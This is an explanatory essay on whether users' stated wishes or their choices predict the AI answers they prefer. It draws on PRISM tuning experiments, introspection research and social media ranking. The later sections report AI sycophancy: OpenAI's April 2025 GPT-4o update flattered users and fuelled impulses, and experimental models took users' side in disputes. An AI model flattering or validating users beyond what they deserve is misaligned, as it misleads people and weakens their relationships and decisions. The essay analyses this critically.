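The further training used pairs of responses in which a participant had rated one higher than the other. For each pair, pooled tuning tries to maximise:

log σ(β × (boost to the preferred response − boost to the rejected response))

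Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β, set to 0.5, controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. A response's boost is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model. Training therefore raises the probability of the kind of response people preferred, relative to the kind they rejected.

Individual tuning adds a set of numbers for each participant to the model's input, before the conversation. The model calculates the formula once with the participant's own numbers and once with a generic set, and weights the two results equally. Each participant's numbers are a mixture of ten shared components, so training only has to learn ten personal weights from each participant's ratings, which number about 46 in PRISM.

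Returning participants held four sets of conversations, one each about anything they liked, something connected with their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. In each set, they wrote a first message, saw a response from each of the four versions and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They didn't know which version was which, and the versions' positions on the screen were random.

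| Version | Share of first choices | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | about 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | about 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | — | 306 characters |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | -3.6 | 262 characters |

The prompted model came last, although it was the only one with a written description of the user. The order was the same when participants said how much they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription. On average, they would pay 43 cents more for the individually tuned model than for the generic one, and 22 cents less for the prompted model than for the generic one.

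### Why the prompted model came last

Length explains most of why the prompted model's responses were chosen less often in the first choices. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. The prompted model's responses were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which by itself would multiply their odds by 1.57^(−0.44), or about 0.82. The actual figure was 0.80, and adjusting for length raised it to 0.98, or almost no difference.

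The prompted model still scored 1.96 points lower in the ratings after a similar adjustment. That adjustment is less reliable because it uses the length of the whole conversation, and people may talk longer with a model they like.

Model size is a further complication. The researchers randomly gave half the participants a prompted model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the other three versions, and the other half one with 70 billion. Participants rated the larger model six points lower. The prompted models trailed the generic model by 3.6 points on average, so the smaller one must have scored within about a point of it. Adding a profile to the same model therefore made little difference to people's ratings.

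It's unclear why people liked the larger model less. Every version had instructions to keep its responses to about 50 words, and the larger model may have kept closer to that length. Nobody used the larger model without a profile, so the experiment can't show whether the profile made people like it less.

The experiment also compared two kinds of profile. For half the participants, the prompted model received only their demographics, such as age, education and employment. For the other half, it also received the wishes they had written in 2023 and a GPT-4o summary of their PRISM choices. If self-descriptions help, people should prefer the model with the fuller profile.

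Participants didn't detectably prefer a model given their fuller profile to one given only their demographics. Those whose model had only demographics rated it 0.9 points lower, with a 95% interval from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. They were slightly more likely to choose its first response, but that could easily be chance too. A footnote in *PRISM-X* gives average ratings of 52 for demographics and 59 for the fuller profile. Those figures don't fit the regression in the appendix, which shows a gap of about that size between the two sizes of model.

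An example in the appendix suggests why more text might not help. One participant wrote in his statement that people are stronger and more likely to achieve their goals when they work together. This describes his values, but it doesn't help a model answer most questions, especially in 50 words. GPT-4o's summary adds that he likes factual, well-structured and concise responses, which would also suit many other people.

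These results come from 2024 models given fairly simple instructions. The researchers expect profiles to work better in the leading commercial assistants, which can write longer answers and may be better at judging when a fact about the user matters. So the experiment is weak evidence about how much Ruth gains from her custom instructions in a current product.

### What individual tuning added

Individual tuning beat pooled tuning by 1.46 points out of 100, while pooled tuning beat the generic model by 4.33. About three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came from what participants had in common. Based on participants' rankings after their conversations, individual tuning would beat pooled tuning only about 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Participants ranked individual tuning first more often, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after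 correction for multiple comparisons).

The 1.46-point gap also depends on how the researchers handled server failures. Participants sometimes saw an error message instead of a response, most often from the model with pooled tuning, and an error on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically. When the researchers left out the conversations with errors, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. When they left out every set of four conversations in which any model had failed, it was 0.7 points, no larger than the uncertainty in the original estimate. Errors can't explain the lead in first choices, because the 31.8% and 28.5% already exclude those cases.

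Even if the remaining lead is real, it might not come from fitting the model to each person. Individual tuning also changed the training formula and gave the model extra numbers as input, and either change could have made it slightly better for everyone. To test this, researchers could run the model with one person's numbers swapped for another's and see whether that person likes the responses just as much.

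You would expect a small gap because Chen and colleagues' earlier analysis found that six conversations revealed almost nothing about any one person's preferred response length. The model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings can also adapt to people without knowing who they are. If people who ask about grief tend to want gentler answers than people who ask about tax, the model can learn this from the ratings and answer more gently when a user mentions a funeral.

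Participants also said which first response felt most personalised. They picked the response from the model with pooled tuning more often than the one from the prompted model, although pooled tuning gave the model no information about who they were. In 79% of cases, the response that felt most personalised was also their favourite, so users may call a response personalised simply because they think it is good.

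### Simulating the same participants

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographics, values and written wishes, so comparing its rankings with the person's shows how well those self-descriptions predict the person's preferences.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. As a benchmark, they compared each participant's ranking of the four models with the order implied by that participant's ratings.

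| Predictor of a participant's ranking | Kendall's τ | Favourite model correct |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The same ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |

The last row is calculated from the published win rates. Giving everyone the overall ranking, which runs from individual tuning down to the prompted model, puts an average of 59% of pairs in the right order, so τ is 0.59 − 0.41, or 0.18. GPT-4o did worse than this when it held its own conversations and only slightly better when it could read the real ones. The real conversations let it see which responses were good, so even that small lead may not come from the profile.

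Participants gave their rankings and ratings in the same sitting, so the 0.57 doesn't measure how stable their preferences are over time. They would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks. Their ratings also reflect their experience of the conversations, which no profile could contain.

GPT-4o strongly favoured the models listed first, but people didn't. When it had held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model in its list as the best 45% of the time and the last model 7% of the time. People chose the first position 24% of the time and the last 29%. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one model overall, but the bias still makes predictions for individuals less accurate. Simulated users also repeated phrases from their profiles more than the real participants did, scoring 3.6 out of 10 for this compared with 1.4.

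The simulations recovered the rough order of the four models' popularity. That may be enough for developers who only want to know which model most people prefer. But when GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning, the reverse of the human result. The difference between the two was small, but it was the most important one for testing personalisation. Researchers have since improved on GPT-4o with a profile, and the newer simulators might do better.

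### Old wishes, and what people find acceptable

The written wishes in the fuller profiles were nearly two years old, but changed preferences probably don't explain why they failed to help. When returning participants saw the wishes they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, even though the share of them who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32% in that time.

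When the researchers invited participants to edit their statements, 47% made changes, usually small ones. Some edits added exceptions to a rule or limited it to certain situations. People easily agree with their own words, especially when those words say that an AI should be honest and polite, so asking them to write new statements without seeing the old ones would be a stricter test of stability. Still, there is little sign that outdated wishes caused the prompted model's poor results, and even a wish that stays the same for years can be a poor predictor of which of two responses someone will prefer.

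Participants also rated six ways of personalising an AI on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table gives the average of these three ratings for each way, on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated from the published regression.

| What the AI would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
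| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as personality or mood | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

The researchers call the first two methods active, because users deliberately tell the AI what they want, and call the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. The camera accounts for much of that gap. Chat history, which commercial assistants already use, scored much closer to the active methods.

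Asking users to write instructions was the most acceptable method, but adding such instructions to a profile brought no detectable benefit in this experiment. Asking for ratings was almost as acceptable, and ratings supplied the data for the two versions that people liked best. But tuning the model to each person's ratings gained little over tuning it to everyone's pooled ratings, so Ruth might benefit nearly as much from other people's ratings as from her own.

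People rated chat history about 6 points below written instructions for usefulness, but about 15 points below for control. An assistant could narrow the gap in control by showing users what it has concluded from their conversations and letting them correct it, as participants did in the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues.

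## Why reports and choices differ

PRISM participants still agreed with their written wishes after two years, yet people didn't detectably prefer a model that had those wishes in its profile. Gaps like this have four main explanations. People may not know what drives their choices. The question they answered may not measure the same thing as the analysis. They may form a preference only when they have to choose. Finally, their choices may be too erratic for any description to predict. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each implies that the gap should shrink under different conditions.

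### How much people know about their own choices

If people lack insight into their choices, their explanations should miss real influences and include false ones, even straight after choosing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

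In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it added to the impact. Those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions with common-sense theories about what would affect someone, rather than by observing their own thinking. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

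If that is right, Ruth might say she picks answers for their accuracy without noticing that their length also affects her choice. The reasons PRISM participants gave for choosing a response were indeed almost unrelated to its length.

But the two psychologists admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. Shoppers choosing among identical stockings had no good reason to prefer any of them, so position could easily affect their choice. Two answers from an assistant usually differ in ways that people can see and care about.

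In experiments on *choice blindness*, people seem to have even less insight into their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

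In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Each of 50 people saw four responses they had rejected, under headings that labeled them as the ones they had selected. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", but then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly identified Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

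The swaps may test people's memory for a text more than their knowledge of their tastes. The texts were unfamiliar, and after a swap people saw only one response and had no obvious reason to distrust the page. Some of them gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. People notice more changes when the subject matters to them. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, they caught between a third and a half of the changes to their answers on moral and political questions. Ruth's explanation of a single choice may therefore be unreliable, but she could still be right that she usually likes short answers.

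A better test of that kind of knowledge compares the weight people say they gave each feature with the weight estimated from many of their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights that best explained the choices.

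The correlation between people's reports and their choices averaged 0.80 for homes, and 0.86 in a second version of the study. For films, it was 0.57. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned more for accurate guesses, but their guesses reached correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So people knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't work out from seeing them. When 147 decision scientists predicted the correlation for homes, their average was 0.44, and most guessed too low.

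Studies from the 1970s and 1980s found less insight, partly because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the features. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did. Many of the others took shortcuts, such as looking at a single feature. An analysis that ignores these shortcuts can estimate the wrong weights, which makes accurate self-reports look wrong.

The conditions also made insight easier than it would be with an assistant. The features were explicit, the researchers had told people to notice how they were choosing, and the questions came straight afterwards. An AI answer doesn't come with a list of its features, and people filling in a sign-up form have to describe choices they haven't made yet. Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers couldn't tell who was accurate from questionnaires about self-insight. So a company couldn't learn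 how far to trust Ruth's other answers by asking her how well she knows herself.

In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) found less evidence that people know what drives their choices. Of 471 people who each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices are too few to estimate precisely how much each attribute mattered to a person, so many of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates. Together, the studies suggest that people have partial insight into their choices, and more of it when the features are easy to see.

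### Asking about one thing and measuring another

Reports and choices can seem to conflict even if people know themselves perfectly. If Ruth ticks "concise" to mean "free of padding" and an analyst counts words, her choices can seem to contradict her answer. If this explains the gap, it should shrink when analysts' measures better match what people mean, even if people become no more self-aware. PRISM's results fit this explanation. People's stated priorities were linked to their ratings when analysts used other people's perceptions of the models, but not when they used text features alone.

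*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people explain why they prefer one response to another. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask what this means. The annotator prefers the longer one because the shorter one asks the user to rephrase "in English", which the annotator found snarky. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the annotator likes detail.

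The same researchers counted how often certain themes came up in these explanations and in what PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave.

| Theme | General statements in PRISM | Reasons for particular choices in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

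Bell and colleagues point out that people rarely mention a quality the model already has. Someone can care a great deal about tone but never give it as a reason for their choice, because both responses are polite. If so, people may sincerely hold a priority that doesn't predict their choices.

However, the two columns come from different people doing different tasks. PRISM participants described the AI they wanted, while HelpSteer2 annotators justified their judgements of responses to prompts someone else had supplied. The counts also rely on keywords, so they may miss complaints about tone that use other words. A study would have to ask the same people both questions to show whether their priorities change when they look at a particular answer.

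The mismatch explanation can excuse almost any failure, because an analyst can always say that people meant something else. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that *helpful* might mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking the question twice won't reveal the difference if each person sticks to one meaning.

Analysts could use each person's own perceptions of a response, but liking something changes how people perceive it. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warm or cold. Most students who saw the warm version found the accent attractive, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The students denied that how much they liked him had influenced their judgement. A user may likewise call an answer concise because she enjoyed reading it.

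### Preferences formed while choosing

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference when asked about it, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than having it already. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Setting a slider and choosing between two answers may also bring different considerations to mind. If so, Ruth's tick and her choice can differ without either being a mistake.

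If this explanation is right, people's preferences should shift with the wording of a question or the options on offer. Some of the evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compares each person's ratings of requests that mean much the same thing. In about 17% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so the differences could also come from inattention or random error.

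Later work on choice blindness provides stronger evidence. According to Wu, when researchers secretly swapped the face people had chosen for another, people carried the false preference into later choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If a false record of a preference can change it, the preference can't have been very firm.

Some preferences that look improvised may be stable but conditional. Ruth might always want short answers about code and long ones about her health. Her preferred length would vary between conversations, as it did among PRISM participants, but someone who knew her rule could predict it each time. Researchers would have to observe her preference on the same kind of request several times to tell whether it was conditional or improvised.

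One PRISM participant asked whether Kanye is a good role model and rated the same neutral reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came first. With only two ratings, this effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

### When people contradict themselves

Ruth's description could also be accurate, and her choices could be a poor measure of what she likes. If so, people should often choose differently when they see the same item again, and descriptions should predict choices better as researchers average over more of them.

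People don't always choose consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. The researchers had selected pairs whose options differed substantially, so the inconsistency probably wasn't due to options being too similar. But the other 32% weren't necessarily reversals, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time.

Ratings can vary even more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person rated two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. In 44 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were the same. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

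The paper takes such swings as a sign that the person had no real preference. The rating may instead have depended on the other responses shown. PRISM participants rated opening responses side by side, so the same greeting could have been the best of one set and the worst of another.

People seem more consistent when they describe responses than when they judge them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Rating similarity is a different task from stating a preference, and a one-point shift can still turn "slightly better" into "about the same", but the result suggests that careless reading isn't the only source of noise in preferences.

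Different measures of the same person's preference also disagree. In *PRISM-X*, the model that participants rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases. Their stated favourites matched their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Guessing among the four models would give 25%.

How much does noise lower a correlation? Suppose any two of a person's choices correlate at 0.1 as measures of their taste for length. A standard formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses for human ratings, gives the reliability of an average over n choices:

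reliability = n × 0.1 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.1)

The average of six choices has a reliability of 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. Even a perfect description of someone's taste would correlate with that average at only √0.4, or 0.63. If a sign-up question had a reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.6 with people's taste, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.34.

| Choices per person | Reliability of the average | Perfect description | Good sign-up question |
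|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The sign-up question is equally good in every row. Only the quality of the data on choices changes.

PRISM's data are much noisier than this. The correlation of 0.02 between the two halves of people's conversations implies a reliability of about 0.04 for all the conversations together. At that reliability, a perfect description would correlate at 0.20 with the estimates, and the good sign-up question at 0.11.

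An analyst could divide the 0.11 by the shrinkage, 0.18, and recover the true value of 0.6. But dividing also enlarges the margin of error. With 1,000 people, it grows from about 0.06 in each direction to about 0.35, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.95. Noise may explain why an observed correlation is weak, but that doesn't show that the underlying relationship is strong.

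Noise in people's choices also lowers the score of every method that tries to predict them. In the lottery experiment, both agents predicted the same new decisions, so randomness in those decisions can't explain why the agent that was given past choices did better. Randomness can't explain a bias that most people share either, because random errors largely cancel out in a big group.

### Ideal partners and actual ones

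Research on romantic partners is the closest parallel, because people describe an ideal and then react to real people. In 2008, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel published a study of students at speed-dating events. Beforehand, men rated looks as more important than women did, and women rated earning prospects as more important than men did. When the students met potential partners, each trait influenced men's and women's interest about equally. A student's stated ideals also did little to predict which traits attracted that student.

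A much larger study of 10,358 people in 43 countries found that people's ideals for a partner do predict attraction, though weakly (Eastwick, Sparks et al., 2024, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*). The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure a match, which they have long disputed.

One method tests whether a single trait in a partner, such as intelligence, is more strongly linked to attraction among people who say that trait matters more to them. The average effect was only 0.04. The other method compares a person's whole list of 35 ideals with the partner's whole list of traits, and gave an effect of 0.19.

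These results are compatible because many tiny effects can add up. If the 35 traits were unrelated to each other, effects of 0.04 would combine to 0.04 × √35, or about 0.24. Real traits overlap, so the total should be lower.

But a whole list of ideals can match a partner just because nearly everyone wants a kind partner and people who like their partners tend to call them kind. The 0.19 already comes from a corrected version of the measure. When the researchers also accounted for how well each partner fitted what people in general want, the effect of matching someone's own ideals fell to 0.11. Similarly, an assistant can match a profile that asks for accurate, clear answers just because nearly everyone wants such answers.

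People might also adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have, but this probably isn't the main reason ideals and partners match, since effects were similar for people who had reported their ideals before the relationship began.

PRISM's test of stated priorities resembled the single-trait method, so its small effects don't rule out a larger effect for a long list of wishes. But small effects can add up less across PRISM's seven priority sliders than across 35 traits. When Chen and colleagues used all seven priorities together to predict which response people preferred, accuracy hardly changed.

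The worldwide study also found shared biases that noise can't explain. Men and women both underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, especially women. Men underestimated the importance of earning potential, and women overestimated it. This pattern could come from limited insight, or from a difference between the attractiveness people imagine when they fill in a form and what they respond to in a particular person.

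### Wording a question for users

If limited insight is the problem, a company should ask Ruth what she wants, not why she chose something. It should also make the relevant feature easy to see, for example by showing her a short and a long answer with the same content and labelling the difference. That would be closer to the conditions in which people accurately reported how much weight they gave each feature.

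When there is a mismatch, questions should be worded in terms of something the assistant can change. "Should I usually keep answers under 100 words?" is less open to interpretation than "How important is conciseness?" For qualities that are harder to count, such as warmth, two sample replies would show Ruth what the company means. Asking her about politeness is of little use if every reply she could get will be polite.

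If preferences depend on the request, the company should ask about a specific kind of request, such as "When you ask for code, do you want it with or without an explanation?" Mentioning both options reduces the risk that the wording suggests an answer. The question may work better when users ask for code than at sign-up, when they have to imagine the situation. The company could ask a similar question when they start using the assistant for something else.

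A company can make self-descriptions more reliable by asking about the same preference in two or three ways and averaging the answers. It can also offer "no preference", so that people without one don't have to invent an answer. Better wording does little about noise in people's later choices, however. To find out whether a question predicts those choices, the company needs many choices from each person, or enough people to detect a correlation that the noise has greatly weakened.

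## Which evidence shows what a person wants

A company that checks its sign-up questions against people's later choices assumes that the choices show what people want. If a user ticks "concise" and then picks the longer answer, most experiments so far would treat the tick as the error. Someone could instead treat the choice as the error, and nothing in the data would contradict them.

There are good reasons to trust choices. Ruth has to read the answer she picks and perhaps act on it, while she can tick a box without effort or consequences. She is reacting to an actual response, so she doesn't have to guess what a company means by "warm". She also doesn't need to know why she likes it, so if worked examples appeal to her and she has never noticed, her choices will still reflect that. But these advantages are smaller in experiments than in ordinary use. In PRISM, the main consequence of a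 rating was which model the participant talked to next.

A person's statements can express rare wishes and firm prohibitions, which are hard to learn from choices, and also goals that their choices keep overriding. Suppose Ruth is learning French and wants the assistant to make her attempt each sentence before it translates. Every evening she is tired and picks the answer that includes the translation. After a month, nothing in her choices shows that goal. People can also regret a choice later.

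What people say they want can reflect who they would like to be. Ruth, for example, may say she wants blunt criticism of her writing because she thinks a serious writer would want it. If she hates getting it and stops writing, her statement was a poor guide to which replies would help her.

### Flattery and the thumbs-up

An assistant is *sycophantic* if it agrees with users or praises them more than they deserve. Sycophancy is a useful test because people may enjoy it without asking for it. PRISM participants mentioned truthfulness far more often than most other values when they wrote about the AI they wanted. Yet those who returned for *PRISM-X* rated models 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point on a ten-point scale of sycophancy.

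OpenAI ran into the same conflict with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model more sycophantic. During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

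Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model, all of which are revealed preferences. The users seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' reactions and launched it.

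The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the users' choices were wrong and the testers were right. User feedback was also among the signals that alarmed OpenAI over the weekend, so people's reactions to the same model may have changed with more use, or a small trial may have missed the people who disliked it. The account has no figures for how many users wanted the update removed, and many may have been happy with it. The testers were judging the model as professionals, not describing their own preferences as users.

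The episode is better evidence about what a company can learn from users' quick approval. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and said that in future it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had an entire section against sycophancy.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. That is true of tone, but more settings wouldn't solve the problem of flattery. If people choose the flattering version because flattery is pleasant, a settings menu would only let them make that choice permanently.

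### What happens after the conversation

Researchers have to measure flattery's other effects on people to find out whether their approval of it is misleading. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on disputes between people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person whom most human judges had considered wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made on scales from 1 to 7.

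| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that looked only at ratings and return visits would choose it. The experimental model was realistic, since it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

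Whether people got what they wanted depends on why they asked. If Ruth wanted comfort after a row with her sister, the sycophantic model gave her some. If she wanted to know whether to apologise, it gave her a slanted answer, and she had little chance of noticing because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, so it's unclear how many apologies were never made. In some of the real conflicts, the participant may not have owed anyone an apology.

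A task with a right answer avoids this ambiguity because everyone is trying to find the answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Of those who worked with an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted it. A chatbot explicitly instructed to confirm people's guesses had much the same effect as the ordinary one.

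The paper's mathematical argument explains why even a perfectly logical person would be misled. Suppose Ruth guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and that a tenth of the sequences the real rule allows also fit her guess. She believes the examples are a fair sample. Each one that fits is then ten times as likely if her guess is right as it is if the rule is any even numbers:

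new odds on her guess = old odds × 10

After three examples, she has gone from even odds on her guess to 1,000 to 1 in its favor. But if the chatbot picked the examples to fit her guess, they would have fitted whether or not it was right, so they give her no evidence for it. Her reasoning is sound, but she is mistaken about where the examples came from. She might well give the chatbot a thumbs-up because the examples seemed helpful.

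Personal advice differs greatly from a number puzzle, and any harm from it may take weeks to appear. The main finding of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is in its title. In one of its studies, researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic assistant, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers asked about each session, including how helpful the assistant was, and tracked how well participants felt other people understood them and how satisfied they were with their social lives. Including a group without an assistant let the researchers separate the effects of flattery from those of talking to an AI at all.

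A session rating can't include that kind of downside, because it affects Ruth's evenings with her friends, outside the session. She may never connect it to her assistant, so asking her to reflect on the assistant might not reveal it either.

People who notice the flattery react to it differently. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users wrote about it. Some felt that praise had become meaningless, and a few lost confidence in work they had been proud of. Others valued the validation and said it helped their mental health. So even on reflection, some people may not want an assistant that pushes back.

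### Two selves with one account

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer, because they rank posts by what people click on, reply to and share. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected with those users would have seen if posts had been shown newest first. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

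Milli and colleagues then examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted. The posts it selected contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but there was some evidence that users would see more posts they already agreed with. Asking people what they want may therefore not fix sycophancy in AI assistants. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people were more satisfied with an AI that shared their opinion, and some might request one if a company asked.

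The Twitter users gave opinions about posts, which is much closer to rating a response than to filling in a sign-up form. The study is evidence that a considered opinion can differ from a click, but it doesn't show that a general self-description would be as good a guide to what a person wants as that opinion. Experiments on assistants often group clicks, votes and careful ratings as "choices", although a considered rating may be more like a statement than a click.

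In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model why clicks mislead. They treat each user as having two selves, an impulsive one that wants whatever is tempting now and a reflective one that compares the content with other uses of the time. The person consumes the next item whenever the impulsive self wants it, and the reflective self decides only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

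A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose Ruth opens an app, and after every post there is a probability p that her impulsive self takes over and keeps scrolling. Otherwise her reflective self decides, and it always wants to leave. The number of posts she sees is then, on average:

1 / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, Ruth sees two posts. If the company makes its posts more tempting and p rises to 0.9, she sees ten. Either way, her reflective self wanted to stop after the first. Amir also sees ten posts, but his reflective self finds each of them worth reading. The company's records of the two ten-post sessions look the same, so collecting more records like these won't help it tell the two apart. It would need another kind of evidence, such as whether Ruth deletes the app one morning when nothing is tempting her.

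An assistant that ends each reply with a question that is hard to resist could lengthen conversations in the same way. But most requests to an assistant have a purpose, which limits the temptation to keep talking. If Ruth wants a spreadsheet formula, she will leave once it works, so a long session is more likely to mean that the formula didn't work.

Another assumption in the model is that the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. That is reasonable for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it. It is less obvious for Ruth the writer. Her reflective self demands blunt criticism, but the impulsive self that gets her chapters written prefers encouragement.

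### What developers tell their models to aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published answers on whose wishes count. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. So if Ruth writes "be brief", the model should normally be brief, even if it predicts that she would rate a longer answer higher.

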